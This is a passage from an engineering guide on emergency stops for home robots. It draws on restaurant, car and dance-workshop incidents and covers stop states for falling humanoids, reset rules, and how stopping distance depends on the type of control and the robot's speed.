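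None of the students faced any danger, and all of them pressed the switch when asked, so the experiment does not measure reluctance in an emergency. Someone whose child is under a falling robot will not hesitate out of concern for the robot. Hesitation is a greater risk when the robot is behaving oddly but the danger is unclear, and the person is already half inclined to wait. A person who felt they had killed the robot last time has one more reason to wait, though the study did not test this because nobody had to switch the arm off twice. Designers can at least avoid adding to the reluctance by ensuring that a robot never pleads, jokes or looks hurt when somebody reaches for its stop switch.

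### The Haidilao robot and the control app

The most widely seen attempt to stop a humanoid took place at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California. It happened a few weeks before 18 March 2026, according to Ngo's article of that date, *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware*. The robot was entertaining customers when it came too close to a table and its arms knocked plates and chopsticks to the floor. An employee said that someone had switched on a more vigorous dance by accident. The company said the robot was in a "celebration mode" and staff had moved it closer, into a tight space, at a customer's request (Boran, *The robot didn’t go rogue*).

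People in the restaurant disagreed about whether there was any danger. KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* describes a two-minute video in which customers laugh and film the dance. A dancing robot is meant to swing its arms, so the first sign of trouble was a departure from its routine, which most diners didn't know. The danger was real because tables in a hot pot restaurant hold boiling broth.

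Staff noticed and had the right to intervene. They also seem to have believed they could stop the robot, since one of them grabbed it from behind while trying to open its control app. That worker needed both arms to hold the robot, but also needed at least one hand and some attention to use the phone. Two colleagues joined in, and all three had to duck repeatedly to avoid the robot's hands as it kept marching on the spot. They eventually deactivated it, and it froze in the middle of a dance move.

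The only damage was some spilled sauce. Boran notes that it is unclear whether the robot had an emergency stop, so the people trying to stop it either couldn't find one or had trouble operating the app that stood in for it. A fault in the robot might also have delayed the halt, but the practical difficulty would have been the same. A stop that requires a free hand, an unlocked phone and the right screen is hard to use while holding on to the machine.

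Grabbing hold seems to be a natural reaction. The riders at Davis station pulled at the trapped man, and the restaurant workers wrapped their arms around the robot. Both groups acted directly on the problem they could see, and a button across the room or an icon on a phone is separate from that problem. This instinct is dangerous with a strong robot because it brings the rescuer within reach of its limbs and joints.

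### The car button that worked differently at speed

Finding the right control does not help if it does not respond as people expect. On 28 August 2009, a Lexus ES 350 crashed near San Diego at very high speed, killing the driver, Mark Saylor, and three members of his family. Saylor had served in the California Highway Patrol for 19 years and had trained in emergency driving. The car was a loan, and the wrong floor mat for the model had apparently trapped the accelerator pedal. The Los Angeles Times article *Fatal Toyota crash detailed* describes brakes worn and discoloured from long, heavy use against the full force of the engine, a clear sign that Saylor had noticed the danger and was trying to stop the car.

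The car had a push button instead of an ignition key. The button stopped the engine at once when the car was parked, but when the car was moving, the driver had to hold it down for up to three seconds. Los Angeles Times' *Toyota’s runaway-car worries may not stop at floor mats* calculates that the car would have travelled 528 feet (161 metres) in that time, or about 120 miles per hour. According to IEEE Spectrum's *More On Runaway Luxury Cars*, the owner's manual mentioned the three-second hold, but the dashboard did not. Someone driving a borrowed car is unlikely to have read the manual.

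The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, listed the button among the other significant factors in the crash. An earlier accident shows more directly how people misunderstand such a button. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Theft Protection and Rollaway Prevention* (2011) describes a 2007 Toyota Camry that accelerated out of control in California and hit another car, killing the other driver. The Camry's driver did not know that he had to hold the power button down, and told investigators that he had pressed it several times.

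NASA engineers who helped with the investigation attributed this kind of failure to habit. In an emergency, people fall back on the action that they have practised most and that has always worked. Here that was a short push, which did nothing on a moving car, however many times the driver repeated it. The engineers said designers had required the hold because they worried that a driver or passenger might switch off the engine by accident on the road. Makers of robots for homes with toddlers will be tempted to add a delay for the same reason, and it will mislead adults in the same way.

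The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), which writes standards for the car industry, responded in January 2011 with a recommended practice, J2948. Under it, a driver may have to hold the button for between half a second and two seconds to stop a moving vehicle. In December 2011 NHTSA proposed a stricter rule that would require a half-second hold, whether or not the vehicle was moving, and make the engine shut down within one second of the first push. At the Lexus's speed, a car travels about 54 metres in one second and more than 100 in the two seconds SAE allows.

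Consistency probably matters more than the shorter time, because under NHTSA's proposal drivers would practise the emergency action every time they parked. This is awkward for robot designers, because factory rules deliberately give the normal stop and the emergency stop different colours and functions. That separation works for people who have learned both. A family that uses only the normal stop every day will also reach for it in an emergency, so it should do something useful then.

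NHTSA had weaker evidence than regulators usually want. It relied heavily on owners' complaints, most of them uninvestigated, and acknowledged that these could not show how often the problem occurred. It went ahead because the fix was mostly new software and cost very little. A robot maker can apply the same reasoning at the design stage, when changing how a button responds costs even less.

### Off, standby or waiting

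The same car owners also had trouble with the last step, seeing whether the stop had worked. NHTSA had received four complaints in ten years about carbon monoxide from keyless cars that drivers had left running. Two households believed their car was off when it was still on. One owner parked a very quiet Lexus in an attached garage, went to bed and woke at about 2:15 a.m. to a carbon monoxide alarm. Another family left a hybrid switched on while it was running silently on its battery, and the petrol engine later started by itself.

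A physical key had prevented much of this confusion, because its angle showed what state the car was in and the driver could remove it only when the car was in "park". A push button looks the same in every state. One Audi owner pressed the button to switch off the engine and got out, but the car was still in gear and rolled onto the owner's foot. NHTSA proposed alarms for such cases, including a one-second sound outside the vehicle if the driver walked away with the engine or hybrid system still active.

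A home robot's state will be harder to tell than a parked car's. A robot that is standing still may be off, paused between two tasks, or fully powered and waiting for someone to speak to it. After the restaurant robot froze mid-dance, an onlooker could not have known which state it was in. A gentle shutdown can also look like a fault. In Oberlender and Erel's experiment, 3 of the 20 students who saw the arm fold itself up interpreted the movement negatively, and one of them briefly thought the arm had broken down.

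Manufacturers usually mark these states with small symbols. A plain circle means off, and a broken circle with a line through the gap means standby, in which the device still draws power and can wake up. Like the red button on a yellow background, the symbols work only for people who have learned them. Many people probably read the broken circle as "the power button", and it doesn't show whether a robot's arms will stay still. The complaints about cars show that this confusion happens but not how common it would be with robots, so a designer has to measure it on the product itself. Test participants should name the symbol and also say what the robot will do if somebody presses the button, and what it will do if somebody then calls its name.

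### When someone does nothing but watch

Some of these failures would disappear if one person stood by with a hand on the button. *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that tried this. In five three-day workshops, professional dancers, some with disabilities, improvised in close contact with robot arms. One dancer guided the first arm by hand, and a second arm copied its movements next to another dancer. Each arm had its own red button, and each button had a team member whose only job during a dance was to watch and press it if something went wrong.

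The team had to use the emergency stop once for a robot that moved unexpectedly. On 6 February 2024 a dancer was leaning back on some cushions, with her prostheses off, while the team tested a recorded movement. By mistake, they were playing the recording on the wrong arm. The video shows how the alarm spread:

| Time in the video | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:12 | The button operator shifts her gaze to follow the end of the arm as it sinks; the person at the software controls looks up |
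| 0:20 | The dancer draws both arms in and glances at the button operator; the person at the controls makes a worried noise and stands up |
| 0:27 | The arm changes direction and moves quickly towards the dancer's legs |
| 0:29 | The arm comes close to her left thigh, and the operator presses the button |

The operator pressed the stop button about two seconds after the arm turned towards the dancer, and about seventeen seconds after she first followed it with her eyes, and the arm stopped. An untrained person in a living room will almost certainly be slower, because the operator had been briefed, already had her hand over the button and was watching nothing else.

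Even so, she was unsure about two steps. She said "sorry" after pressing the button, and later described her worry about shutting the robot down while a dancer was enjoying the work. She was also afraid she had not pressed it properly. Benford and colleagues recommend practising with the button beforehand to learn how it feels. The other arm kept moving throughout because its own operator saw no reason to stop it.

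In another dance on the same day, the arm brushed against a dancer's back. The button operator tensed up, her hand hovering, but she did not press because she knew that this dancer liked to provoke the robot and she trusted the dancer's judgement. The dancer later described the improvisation as especially rewarding. When a child wrestles with a robot at home, a parent across the room may similarly find it hard to tell whether the child is playing or has a trapped arm, and a visitor who doesn't know the child will find it harder.

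The workshops also show why designers should not treat disabled people only as potential victims. The dancers were skilled at managing falls and collisions, and they learned to sense where the arm was about to go. But the cushions the team added for comfort and safety may have made it harder for the dancer to get away. Designers of stops for people with limited mobility should ask them how they would move clear of the robot and check how the furniture would affect this.

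### Watching people try before the design is fixed

The evidence from robots has large gaps. The restaurant workers were employees who knew the machine, the dancers were professionals, and the students faced no emergency. Escalators and cars provide better evidence of what ordinary people do under stress, but an escalator stays in place and a driver is always in the same seat. The quickest way to fill the gaps for a home robot is to have people try to stop one before deciding where to put the button.

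In an elicitation study, researchers who design gestures and spoken commands show people an effect, such as a machine stopping, and ask what they would do to produce it. For an emergency stop, it is more informative to start with the problem, because people who have time to think up a gesture may do something different when a robot is pushing plates off the table. The following procedure combines both approaches.

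1. **Build a harmless robot that misbehaves.** Use a prototype or a padded mock-up with slow, weak movements and no visible stop control. A hidden operator makes it move and can halt it at any time. A second person, with no other task, holds a real emergency stop that cuts in independently of the operator. Nobody should take part in a session with a machine that could hurt them if both of those people reacted late.

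2. **Recruit the people who will be in the room.** Owners are the easiest to find and the least typical, since they chose the robot and may have read about it. Include children, older people, people with limited movement, sight or hearing, and visitors who have never seen the product. Run some sessions with one person and others with a group, as the riders at Davis station were not alone. For children, get a parent's permission and the child's own agreement, keep a parent present and make the fault silly rather than frightening.

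3. **Say nothing about stopping.** Tell people beforehand that the robot is a prototype which may make mistakes and that they can leave at any time, but do not mention a button, a word or a gesture. Questions about stopping should wait until after the first trial, because asking "How would you stop it?" already tells people that a stop exists.

4. **Stage several kinds of trouble.** The robot might wipe the same patch of table until a plastic cup falls off, follow someone too closely, or keep hold of a toy that a child wants back. Repeat some of these while the participant is carrying a tray, sitting down or standing in the next room. At least one event should be ambiguous, like the dance in the restaurant, to show how long people watch before they decide that something is wrong.

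5. **Let the first attempt fail, briefly.** If the robot halts at the first shout, the team learns one thing about that person. If it carries on for a few more seconds, the team also sees what they try second and third: a louder shout, a hand on the robot's chest, a search for the plug, a call to the owner. Set a short limit in advance, and halt the robot earlier if anyone seems distressed or puts a hand near a joint.

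6. **Record where each chain breaks.** From the video, note when the person first looked worried, what they tried, where their hands went and how they operated anything they found. A push, a long press and five rapid taps are different attempts. Note also what they did once the robot had halted, since someone who turns their back on it believes that it is off.

7. **Ask about beliefs afterwards.** Did they think the robot could be stopped? Did they feel that it was their place to do so, and would they have done it in a friend's house? With the robot standing still, ask whether it is off, paused or waiting, and what would make it move again. Then show the symbols and labels under consideration and ask what each would do.

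8. **Ask for inventions last.** Now halt the robot several times and ask people to suggest a word, a gesture and a place to press that would have had this effect. Try each suggestion again with wet hands, a full tray or a crying child on one arm. People can then drop the ideas that work only at a table in a quiet room.

One way to compare the results is to calculate the probability that two people picked at random made the same first attempt. This is the sum of the squares of the shares of people who made each kind of attempt. If half of a group shout, a third grab the robot and a sixth look for a button, the probability is about 0.39. A figure near 1 means that a single control could match what nearly everyone does anyway, while a low figure means that the design needs several ways to stop, or a single one that people will have to learn. The figure should be calculated separately for each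 group, because a high overall figure can hide that the children all did something else.

The same procedure works for an agentic app. Researchers can give people a test account with pretend money, let the agent start ordering the wrong things or writing to the wrong contacts, and watch whether they type "stop", close the app, switch off the phone or unplug the router. Closing the app may not stop an agent that runs on a company's servers, but a person who closes it and puts the phone away will think the problem is over.

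The team should end up with a list of people's first attempts to stop the robot, ranked by how often each group made them and how much harm could follow if the robot didn't respond. The designers then need to make each attempt stop the robot, make it safe to try, or immediately show the person that they need to do something else.

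## Deciding what state the robot should stop in, and how it restarts

Designers should decide what state the robot will stop in before they design the stop control, because a control that everyone in the room can use is of little help if the robot then falls on the person who used it. A robot vacuum cleaner or lawnmower can just lose power. If a wheeled robot with an arm loses power, it may drop whatever it is carrying, and a two-legged robot may fall over with its load.

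### What happens when a humanoid loses power

A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors at once, so a walking humanoid can't take the next step it needs to stay upright, and it falls. Brakes, the usual remedy on a factory arm, lock the humanoid in a pose that may already be leaning. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), which presents the findings of the IEEE Humanoid Study Group, tells designers to assume that a locked pose is unstable. Prather, who leads the group, ranks stability as the number one safety concern with humanoids in the slide deck *The Future of Humanoid Standards*.

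The group's figures allow a rough estimate of how hard such a robot falls. The average humanoid is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, and nearly all models have hard shells. If the robot's centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor when it stands and 0.1 metres when it lies flat, the fall releases m × g × h = 66 × 9.81 × 0.8, or about 520 joules. If it topples like a stiff pole, its head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second (25 km/h). For comparison, a robot arm just inside the lightest class of the industrial standard, with 10 kilograms moving at 250 millimetres per second, has about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy.

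That comparison shows the scale of the problem but does not predict an injury. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of safety limits for contact with robots, describes Head Impact Power, a measure that links the risk of concussion to power rather than energy. Related research suggests that head injuries get worse the faster the energy arrives. If all 520 joules arrived in 10 milliseconds, the average power would be 52 kilowatts; over 50 milliseconds, it would be about 10 kilowatts. In a real fall, only part of the energy would reach the person, and nobody can calculate how much from the robot's weight alone. A manufacturer has to measure it by dropping the robot on instrumented dummies, including a child-sized one. Even a soft landing can pin a toddler or pet under the robot's 66 kilograms.

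Falls are also common in accident data. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events between people and humanoids into twelve types. The most common type is a robot falling onto a person, with 18 events (14.3 per cent). The paper's table doesn't show how many of these falls followed a power cut.

*Built for the Real World*, by the American company Agility Robotics, describes an earlier version of its humanoid warehouse robot, Digit, that had a safety controller outside its body and fell whenever communication with that controller failed. Agility later put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, so that Digit halts under control before it loses power. A home robot with a wireless stop control needs the same arrangement, or a flat battery in the remote could make the robot fall.

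Cutting the power can still make sense, because a controlled stop relies on balance software that may have failed. A robot thrashing about on the floor can't fall any further, so it should lose power immediately. If the robot is upright, it is better to cut the power only after a controlled stop has failed.

### The alternatives and what they cost

**Freezing in place** is the quickest stop state to explain to a family. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a work cell where the emergency stop makes a humanoid stand still, with enough power left to balance. The paper tentatively likens this to category 1, but leaves open whether and when the robot loses power. If it never does, the stop looks more like category 2, which the factory rules do not accept for an emergency stop. A frozen robot also keeps its grip on any object or person it was holding.

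A humanoid robot may not be able to freeze at all. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) aim to stop the robot in a standing pose with both feet on the ground, but note that from some positions it will fall whatever the stop program does. They use a monitor, trained in simulation, that continually estimates whether a stop would still succeed and triggers one before it is too late.

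In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) measured how often a stop succeeds. They commanded a simulated Unitree G1, a small humanoid, to stop from 179,650 combinations of pose and speed taken from recordings of human movement. The robot stopped on its feet in 96.4 per cent of the trials, so about one stop in 28 failed. Success stayed above 94 per cent at speeds below 2 metres per second and declined at higher speeds, with the limit at around 2 to 3 metres per second. Two metres per second is a jogging pace, which a robot has no reason to reach in a kitchen, so a speed limit is probably the easiest way to make the stop more reliable.

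Their system also checks whether a stop is likely to work. If not, it switches the joints to damping, in which they resist movement but no longer hold a pose. The check wrongly approved 3.89 per cent of the stops that would have failed, and 99.78 per cent of its approvals were correct. If these figures describe the same trials as the success rate, the check approved about 113,000 stops, although the robot could have stopped successfully in 173,259 trials. Roughly a third of the stoppable cases would then have ended in an unnecessary fall. That may be acceptable on an empty test floor, but a designer wants to avoid any unnecessary fall beside a toddler.

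**Sitting or kneeling before the power goes off** fits category 1 best. If the robot's centre of mass is 0.4 metres up when it kneels, a fall from there releases about 190 joules, compared with 520 from standing. But getting down takes time and space. The robot can trap a cat or close a knee joint on a child's fingers on the way down, and it may not have room to descend between a chair and a table.

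Agility's latest robot, Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, already lowers itself near people. According to the company's press release, quoted in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026), the robot responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position" when its sensors detect someone. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. This is a protective stop, since nobody presses anything, but stepping aside to avoid someone is not a stop.

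Digit 5 therefore shows that a humanoid can lower itself on cue, but it still needs an emergency stop because its sensors may miss someone. Agility built it for industry and expects to reach homes later. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) adds that legged robots remain less predictable near people than wheeled ones. Copying the behaviour in a home would need care, because a robot that kneels whenever somebody approaches might kneel on a crawling baby.

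**Going limp slowly** needs the least software. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop and Recovery Procedures*, a manual for a four-legged robot, says that the emergency stop puts all the joints into high damping, so the robot may settle to the ground under its own weight. The company's safety page, *Emergency Stop Procedures*, tells users to allow up to about a metre for the robot to stop on flat ground, and more on slopes. This is fairly safe for a robot with four legs, but one with two legs will still tip over, even with its joints damped.

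Engineers can make that fall gentler. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a controller that cut the peak contact force by 68.3 per cent in more than 5,000 simulated falls, compared with a robot that kept trying to walk. But the controller is designed to protect the robot, which twists and stretches out an arm to shield its head and hands, and that arm could hit a bystander. Padding doesn't add this risk. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026), researchers tripped a life-size humanoid, made it slip and cut its power. Soft protectors spread the impact of its falls and lowered the peak pressures. These tests also measured the effects on the robot, so the benefit to a person underneath still needs testing.

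**Holding the load** makes sense when letting go would hurt someone. Brakes that grip when the power fails let an arm do this without electricity, provided the rest of the robot stays upright. But they will also hold a trapped wrist as firmly as a saucepan.

**Backing away** can take pressure off a person the robot is pushing against a wall. But the robot must detect where everyone is to do this safely, and the stop may have been needed because it failed to. It is easier to justify a small, fixed retreat, such as opening the fingers or withdrawing the arm a few centimetres along the path it just took.

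Prather and Keller arrange behaviour after an emergency stop, fault or power loss in five levels, offered as an example for future standards:

- Level 0: the robot cuts power to everything.
- Level 1: brakes take the energy out of its movement.
- Level 2: it curls up, whatever is around it.
- Level 3: it looks at its surroundings and plans a way to a safe state. A variant keeps enough power in reserve to do this after the main supply fails.
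- Level 4: it always moves in such a way that a failure would not endanger anyone nearby, for example by standing so that it would collapse away from people.

A higher level isn't always better in a home. Level 3 depends on cameras and planning during an emergency, whereas a family can learn what a level 2 robot will do. Level 4 is the most attractive because it works even if nobody reaches the button, but it restricts the robot all day. Prather and Keller suggest, as an illustration, that a robot stand practically still whenever a person is closer to it than its own height. In a small kitchen, a robot 163 cm tall would then spend much of its time standing still.

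### A procedure for choosing the stop state

The choice depends on what the motors are doing at the moment of the stop, so the designer has to go through the robot's tasks one at a time.

1. **List what the motors are holding up or holding back.** This includes the robot's own body, its load, a door, and any person leaning on it.
2. **Cut the power on paper at the worst moment of each task.** Note what falls, what stays clamped and who could be underneath.
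3. **Compare the alternatives by the harm they could do to people.** Damage to the robot or the crockery should decide only between states that are equally safe for people.
4. **Prefer the state that needs the least knowledge of the room.** If the choice depends on a sensor, decide what the robot does when the sensor is wrong.
5. **Examine the movement into that state.** Prather and Keller point out that a humanoid's balancing movements on the way to safety may themselves create hazards. Measure how long the movement takes, how much space it covers and how often it fails.
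6. **Choose a fallback,** such as damping, for the times when it fails.
7. **Remove tasks that have no acceptable stop state.** A company that cannot make its robot stop safely on stairs should keep it off stairs.

The table applies these steps to six situations. Its entries are engineering judgements, not test results, and a particular robot may need different ones.

| Situation | If the power goes at once | Stop state to aim for |
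|---|---|---|
| Walking on a level floor | The robot topples | Both feet down, then kneel or sit, then power off |
| Carrying hot liquid | The liquid spills, probably over whoever is close | Stand still with the container level until someone takes it or the robot can set it down; then kneel and power off |
| Gripping someone's hand | The grip may loosen or lock, depending on the mechanism | Fingers open and the arm stays still; the robot lowers itself only once the hand is clear |
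| Supporting a person | The person falls, perhaps with the robot on top | Hold the person until a helper takes the weight, or lower them slowly onto a bed or chair |
| On stairs | The robot falls down the stairs, possibly onto someone below | Both feet on the steps and power on; sit on a step only if tests have shown that it can |
| Child or pet underneath | The robot lands on them | Stand still without lowering; kneel and power off once the space is clear |

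In five of the six rows, the robot may have to wait with its motors powered. A designer can argue that this wait is part of the controlled phase of a category 1 stop, as long as the robot eventually reaches a position where the power can go off. The battery limits how long the robot can wait. Digit 5 runs for 90 minutes on a charge, and a home robot that has been working all morning may have far less left, so it needs to warn people and lower itself while it still has enough charge.

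### Why one button cannot fit every case

Whether a robot should keep its grip when it stops depends on the situation. It should hold on to an older man who is using its hand to get up from a chair, but let go of a child who is pulling to free her caught fingers. The force sensors may register much the same thing in both cases, and a person pressing a single button conveys only that something is wrong. Similarly, the robot should lower its body in an empty hallway but not above a dog.

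One solution is to offer two levels of stop. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) describes a wheeled robot built this way. A wireless stop makes its arms hold their position and cuts power to its base, so that people can push it around. A second button, on the robot, cuts the battery power and shuts everything down, including the computer. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans, technology chief of the safety company FORT Robotics, similarly argues for several levels of response in humanoids, because cutting power to a walking one may make matters worse. His company has a commercial interest in more elaborate safety systems, but his point is physically sound.

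Unlike NimbRo's support crew, a babysitter won't know what each stop does, so two emergency stops would make her compare their effects before acting. Using a second press of the same button for the stronger stop is no better. Frightened people may press a button repeatedly, as the Camry driver did with the power button, and a robot that lost power at the second press could fall on them.

The better arrangement for a home is probably one emergency stop that always starts the same sequence: halt, steady the load, lower the body if the space is clear, and cut the power. A separate release to open the fingers should be on the hand, because someone who is caught will already be pulling there. The switch for a full power cut can sit behind a cover, for use once the robot is down. The designer must still choose whether the hand holds or opens when a bystander presses the main stop, so this arrangement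 alone doesn't resolve the case of the man and the child. The hand should open unless the robot is one that supports people. In that case it should hold, and the release on the hand must be easy enough for a small child to work.

### Freeing a trapped person

An emergency stop may leave a person pinned under the robot's body or held in its hand. Freeing them should not depend on battery power, an app, a password or a reset. A reset would be particularly dangerous because it lets a machine that has just hurt someone move again.

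The simplest solution is joints that a person can push by hand when the power is off. If brakes lock the joints, each joint needs a manual release that a rescuer can find and work with one hand. Releasing one limb at a time is slower but safer than using one lever for the whole robot, which would let every raised limb drop at once, perhaps onto the person underneath. The label should tell the rescuer to support the limb before releasing it.

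The robot's body also needs handles. Lifting one end of a 66-kilogram robot means lifting about half its weight, or 33 kilograms. That is too much for many older people, so they should also be able to roll or slide the robot off a trapped person. Designers can test this by asking untrained adults, each working alone and without tools, to free a weighted dummy from under an unpowered robot. If most adults cannot free the dummy, the robot is too heavy or the release is too hard to use, and better instructions won't fix either problem.

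### Who may reset it, and what happens to the old task

Anyone should be able to stop the robot, but there are good reasons to let fewer people reset it. The person resetting it should be old enough to understand the danger and close enough to see all around the robot. An owner watching through the robot's camera from the office cannot see a toddler behind it. The AI should not be able to reset the robot either, because it could then override the stop.

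*Releasing the emergency stop*, part of Robot House's manual for the wheeled service robot Care-O-bot, describes a good way to reset the stop but a bad way for the robot to restart. The user clears away obstacles, releases the buttons, and then holds down a green button on the wireless device while turning a key on the robot. This makes an accidental reset unlikely and keeps the person beside the machine. But the manual also warns that if the robot was navigating when it stopped, it may still have its goal, in which case it "immediately tries to reach it". When in doubt, the user should restart the navigation program.

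A family cannot be expected to know that. Suppose a robot is heading for the table when a child runs in front of it, and a guest stops it. Twenty minutes later, the child is sitting on the floor by the table. The owner releases the stop, meaning only to make the robot usable again, and the robot sets off along its old route. The reset has in effect become a start command, which the factory rules forbid. The old task may also be what caused the emergency.

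The stop itself should cancel the current goal, so nothing is left to resume if a later step fails. The robot should also reject any movement command issued before the reset, including those from a timer, a phone or a company's server. Otherwise, a schedule could send it back to the same job a minute later. Engineers can keep a record of the cancelled task to find out what went wrong, as long as no program can use that record to carry out the task.

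Cancelling a job can also be dangerous, because it may leave the job half-finished. If the robot was cooking, the hob may still be on. After a stop, the robot should report what it left unfinished so that a person can turn off the hob or give a new command.

Getting up again also needs its own command. Rainbow Robotics has users return the emergency stop button to its original position, then separately tell the robot to take up its stance. Rising from its knees is one of the riskier moves a humanoid makes, because its full weight is in motion and a child may be leaning on its back. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* attributes 6 of its 126 events to mishaps while stopping or restarting. The robot should rise slowly, with its protective sensors on, and only after someone has checked that the space around it is clear.

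## Choosing the stop controls and where to put them

A safe stop state helps only if someone can trigger it in time. That person may be a guest in the hallway, a woman in an armchair across the room, or a child whose sleeve has caught in the robot's hand. A control that suits one may be useless to the others, so the designer has to combine several controls that are unlikely to fail together.

### Nine kinds of control

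The entries in this table are engineering judgements, and the times leave out how long a person takes to notice the danger.

| Control | Who can use it, and from where | Time to operate | How it fails | Accidental stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button on the body | Anyone who can get to the robot | Walking time | It faces away, or the robot has fallen on it | Bumps, curious children |
| Wall button | Anyone in a room that has one | Walking time, over a known route | The robot blocks the way; radio or wiring fault | Elbows, confusion with a light switch |
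| Handheld remote | Whoever has it, within radio range | Under a second in the hand, minutes if lost | Flat battery, thick walls | Someone sits on it |
| Worn pendant | The wearer, within radio range | About half a second | The wearer left it by the bed; flat battery | Leaning over, hugging a child |
| Hold-to-run control | One person with a steady grip | A fraction of a second, by letting go | Someone tapes it down | Tired or trembling hands |
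| Spoken word | Anyone within earshot who can speak | About a second | Noise, accents, crying | Television, family talk |
| Gesture | Anyone with a free hand, in view of a camera | One or two seconds | Darkness, furniture, a robot facing away | Waving, stretching, dancing |
| Push or touch on the body | Anyone within arm's length | Almost none for someone already in contact | The robot resists the push | Hugs, pets, chairs |
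| Phone app | An account holder with a connection | Several seconds | Locked phone, wrong screen | Taps in a pocket |

Remotes, pendants and many wall buttons reach the robot by radio, often through a single receiver in its body. If that receiver fails, they all fail, so at least one button should be wired directly to the stop path. Robot House warns that its Care-O-bot also stops when the wireless stop disconnects, which is safer than carrying on but causes more unwanted stops.

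A hold-to-run control, like the enabling switch on a factory pendant, lets the robot move only while someone keeps the control pressed. The robot stops if that person faints or drops the control. This suits short, risky jobs such as helping someone out of a bath, but not an hour of tidying the kitchen, because nobody will hold a switch for that long.

Shouting "stop" is quick and leaves both hands free. But on AgiBot's X2, a humanoid 1.3 metres tall, commands from the remote take priority over those from the app, and spoken commands come last. According to its manual, the robot hears people only through an external clip-on microphone, so it might not hear a guest who doesn't have the microphone. AgiBot plans to add a built-in microphone, but people will have to say a wake word first. Few frightened people will remember a wake word, so "stop" should work without one. The robot will then often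 halt needlessly in a family that says "stop" to its children all day. It is therefore best to treat the word as a normal stop, after which the robot stands still until somebody gives it a new command.

Pushing a robot away is at least as natural as shouting at it, but a humanoid has to resist pushes to stay on its feet. AgiBot says the X2 keeps its balance against moderate forces while it walks. Software would have to distinguish a shove that means "stop" from an accidental knock, and no one should rely on it to do so. Stopping when pushed is easier for robots on a stable wheeled base. Hello Robot's *Stretch 4 Safety Guide*, for example, describes joints that can stop when they detect contact.

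### How far the robot travels before it stops

Suppose a robot is carrying a laundry basket towards a toddler at 0.8 metres per second, the highest speed that AgiBot recommends for daily use of the X2, and that it needs 0.5 metres to brake. A parent takes 1.5 seconds to notice and 2 seconds to walk to the button on the robot and press it, and the system takes 0.2 seconds to respond. The robot covers 0.8 × (1.5 + 2 + 0.2) = 2.96 metres before it begins to brake, so it travels about 3.5 metres before it stops.

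If the parent wears a button, pressing it takes 0.5 seconds and the system responds in 0.3 seconds, so the distance becomes 0.8 × (1.5 + 0.5 + 0.3) + 0.5, or about 2.3 metres. These figures are illustrative, and a manufacturer has to measure its own.

Half a metre may be too low an estimate for braking. Rainbow Robotics says its four-legged robot, the RBQ, needs up to about 1 metre to stop, which would raise the totals to about 4.0 and 2.8 metres.

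Speed makes a bigger difference than the choice of button. The table uses the same reaction times and braking rate at every speed, so the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The fastest case, 1.4 metres per second, is the typical walking speed of 1X's household humanoid NEO, according to Humanoid.guide's *1X NEO humanoid guide*.

| Speed | Braking distance | Total with a button on the body | Total with a worn button |
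|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 0.1 m | 1.6 m | 1.0 m |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.5 m | 3.5 m | 2.3 m |
| 1.4 m/s | 1.5 m | 6.7 m | 4.8 m |

A robot that slows to 0.4 metres per second near people and has a stop button on its body travels less far before stopping than a faster robot whose user wears the button. At 1.4 metres per second, a robot would cross most living rooms before anyone could stop it with either button.

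The example also assumes that the robot doesn't walk away from the person chasing it. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second gains only 0.6 metres per second on a robot leaving at 0.8, so closing a gap of 2 metres takes 3.3 seconds instead of 1.4. With the worn button, about two-thirds of the delay is the time it takes to notice the danger, which no stop control can shorten.

### What robots ship with

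A fair test of any of these products is whether a dinner guest who had never seen it could stop it without help. Judging by the published instructions, a guest could probably stop some of them but almost certainly not others.

Care-O-bot 4, a wheeled service robot, has the best arrangement of stop controls. *Care-O-bot 4 Safety* shows one button on the front of the torso, another on the rear, and a red button on a wireless control. A guest can reach a button from the front or the back, or use the wireless one if it is in sight. Rainbow Robotics also supplies its RB-Y1 with a stop button and a remote stop. In *E‑Stop Basics*, the company tells owners to keep the stop within reach during all first tests and, before they try anything else, to check that pressing it halts the robot.

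The RBQ has a push button on its rear, which a guest could probably work out after getting behind the robot. Its control software has a second button, marked "Emergency", at the top of the screen. The button on the body makes the joints resist movement, while the one on the screen cuts power to all the motors, after which the robot can slide or roll on a slope. Someone who has learned one button may be surprised by what the other does.

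*Equanimity in HRI* (Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya, 2026) notes that the emergency stop button on Pepper, a sociable robot on wheels, is on the back just below the neck. Aldebaran's *PEPPER* instructs users to press it through the robot's soft cover. Most guests would not find it because they wouldn't know the cover hides a button. Aldebaran lists a fall as one reason to press it, but if Pepper has fallen backwards, the button may be underneath. One good feature for families is that the button can stay pressed while someone cleans or stores the robot, so accidentally touching the power button won't start it.

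Stretch 4, a wheeled robot with one arm, has an illuminated button on its head. A tap stops the main joints, and holding the button for more than two seconds lets them move again. This is a good arrangement because people habitually give buttons a short press, which here stops the robot. Designers who copy it should make sure that a frightened person cannot stop the robot and then restart it with one long press. A guest could find the button easily but might take it for a lamp. The robot's maker, Hello Robot, also warns that the button is not equivalent to an industrial emergency stop and carries no safety guarantees, and that Stretch is for researchers and lacks the certification for home use.

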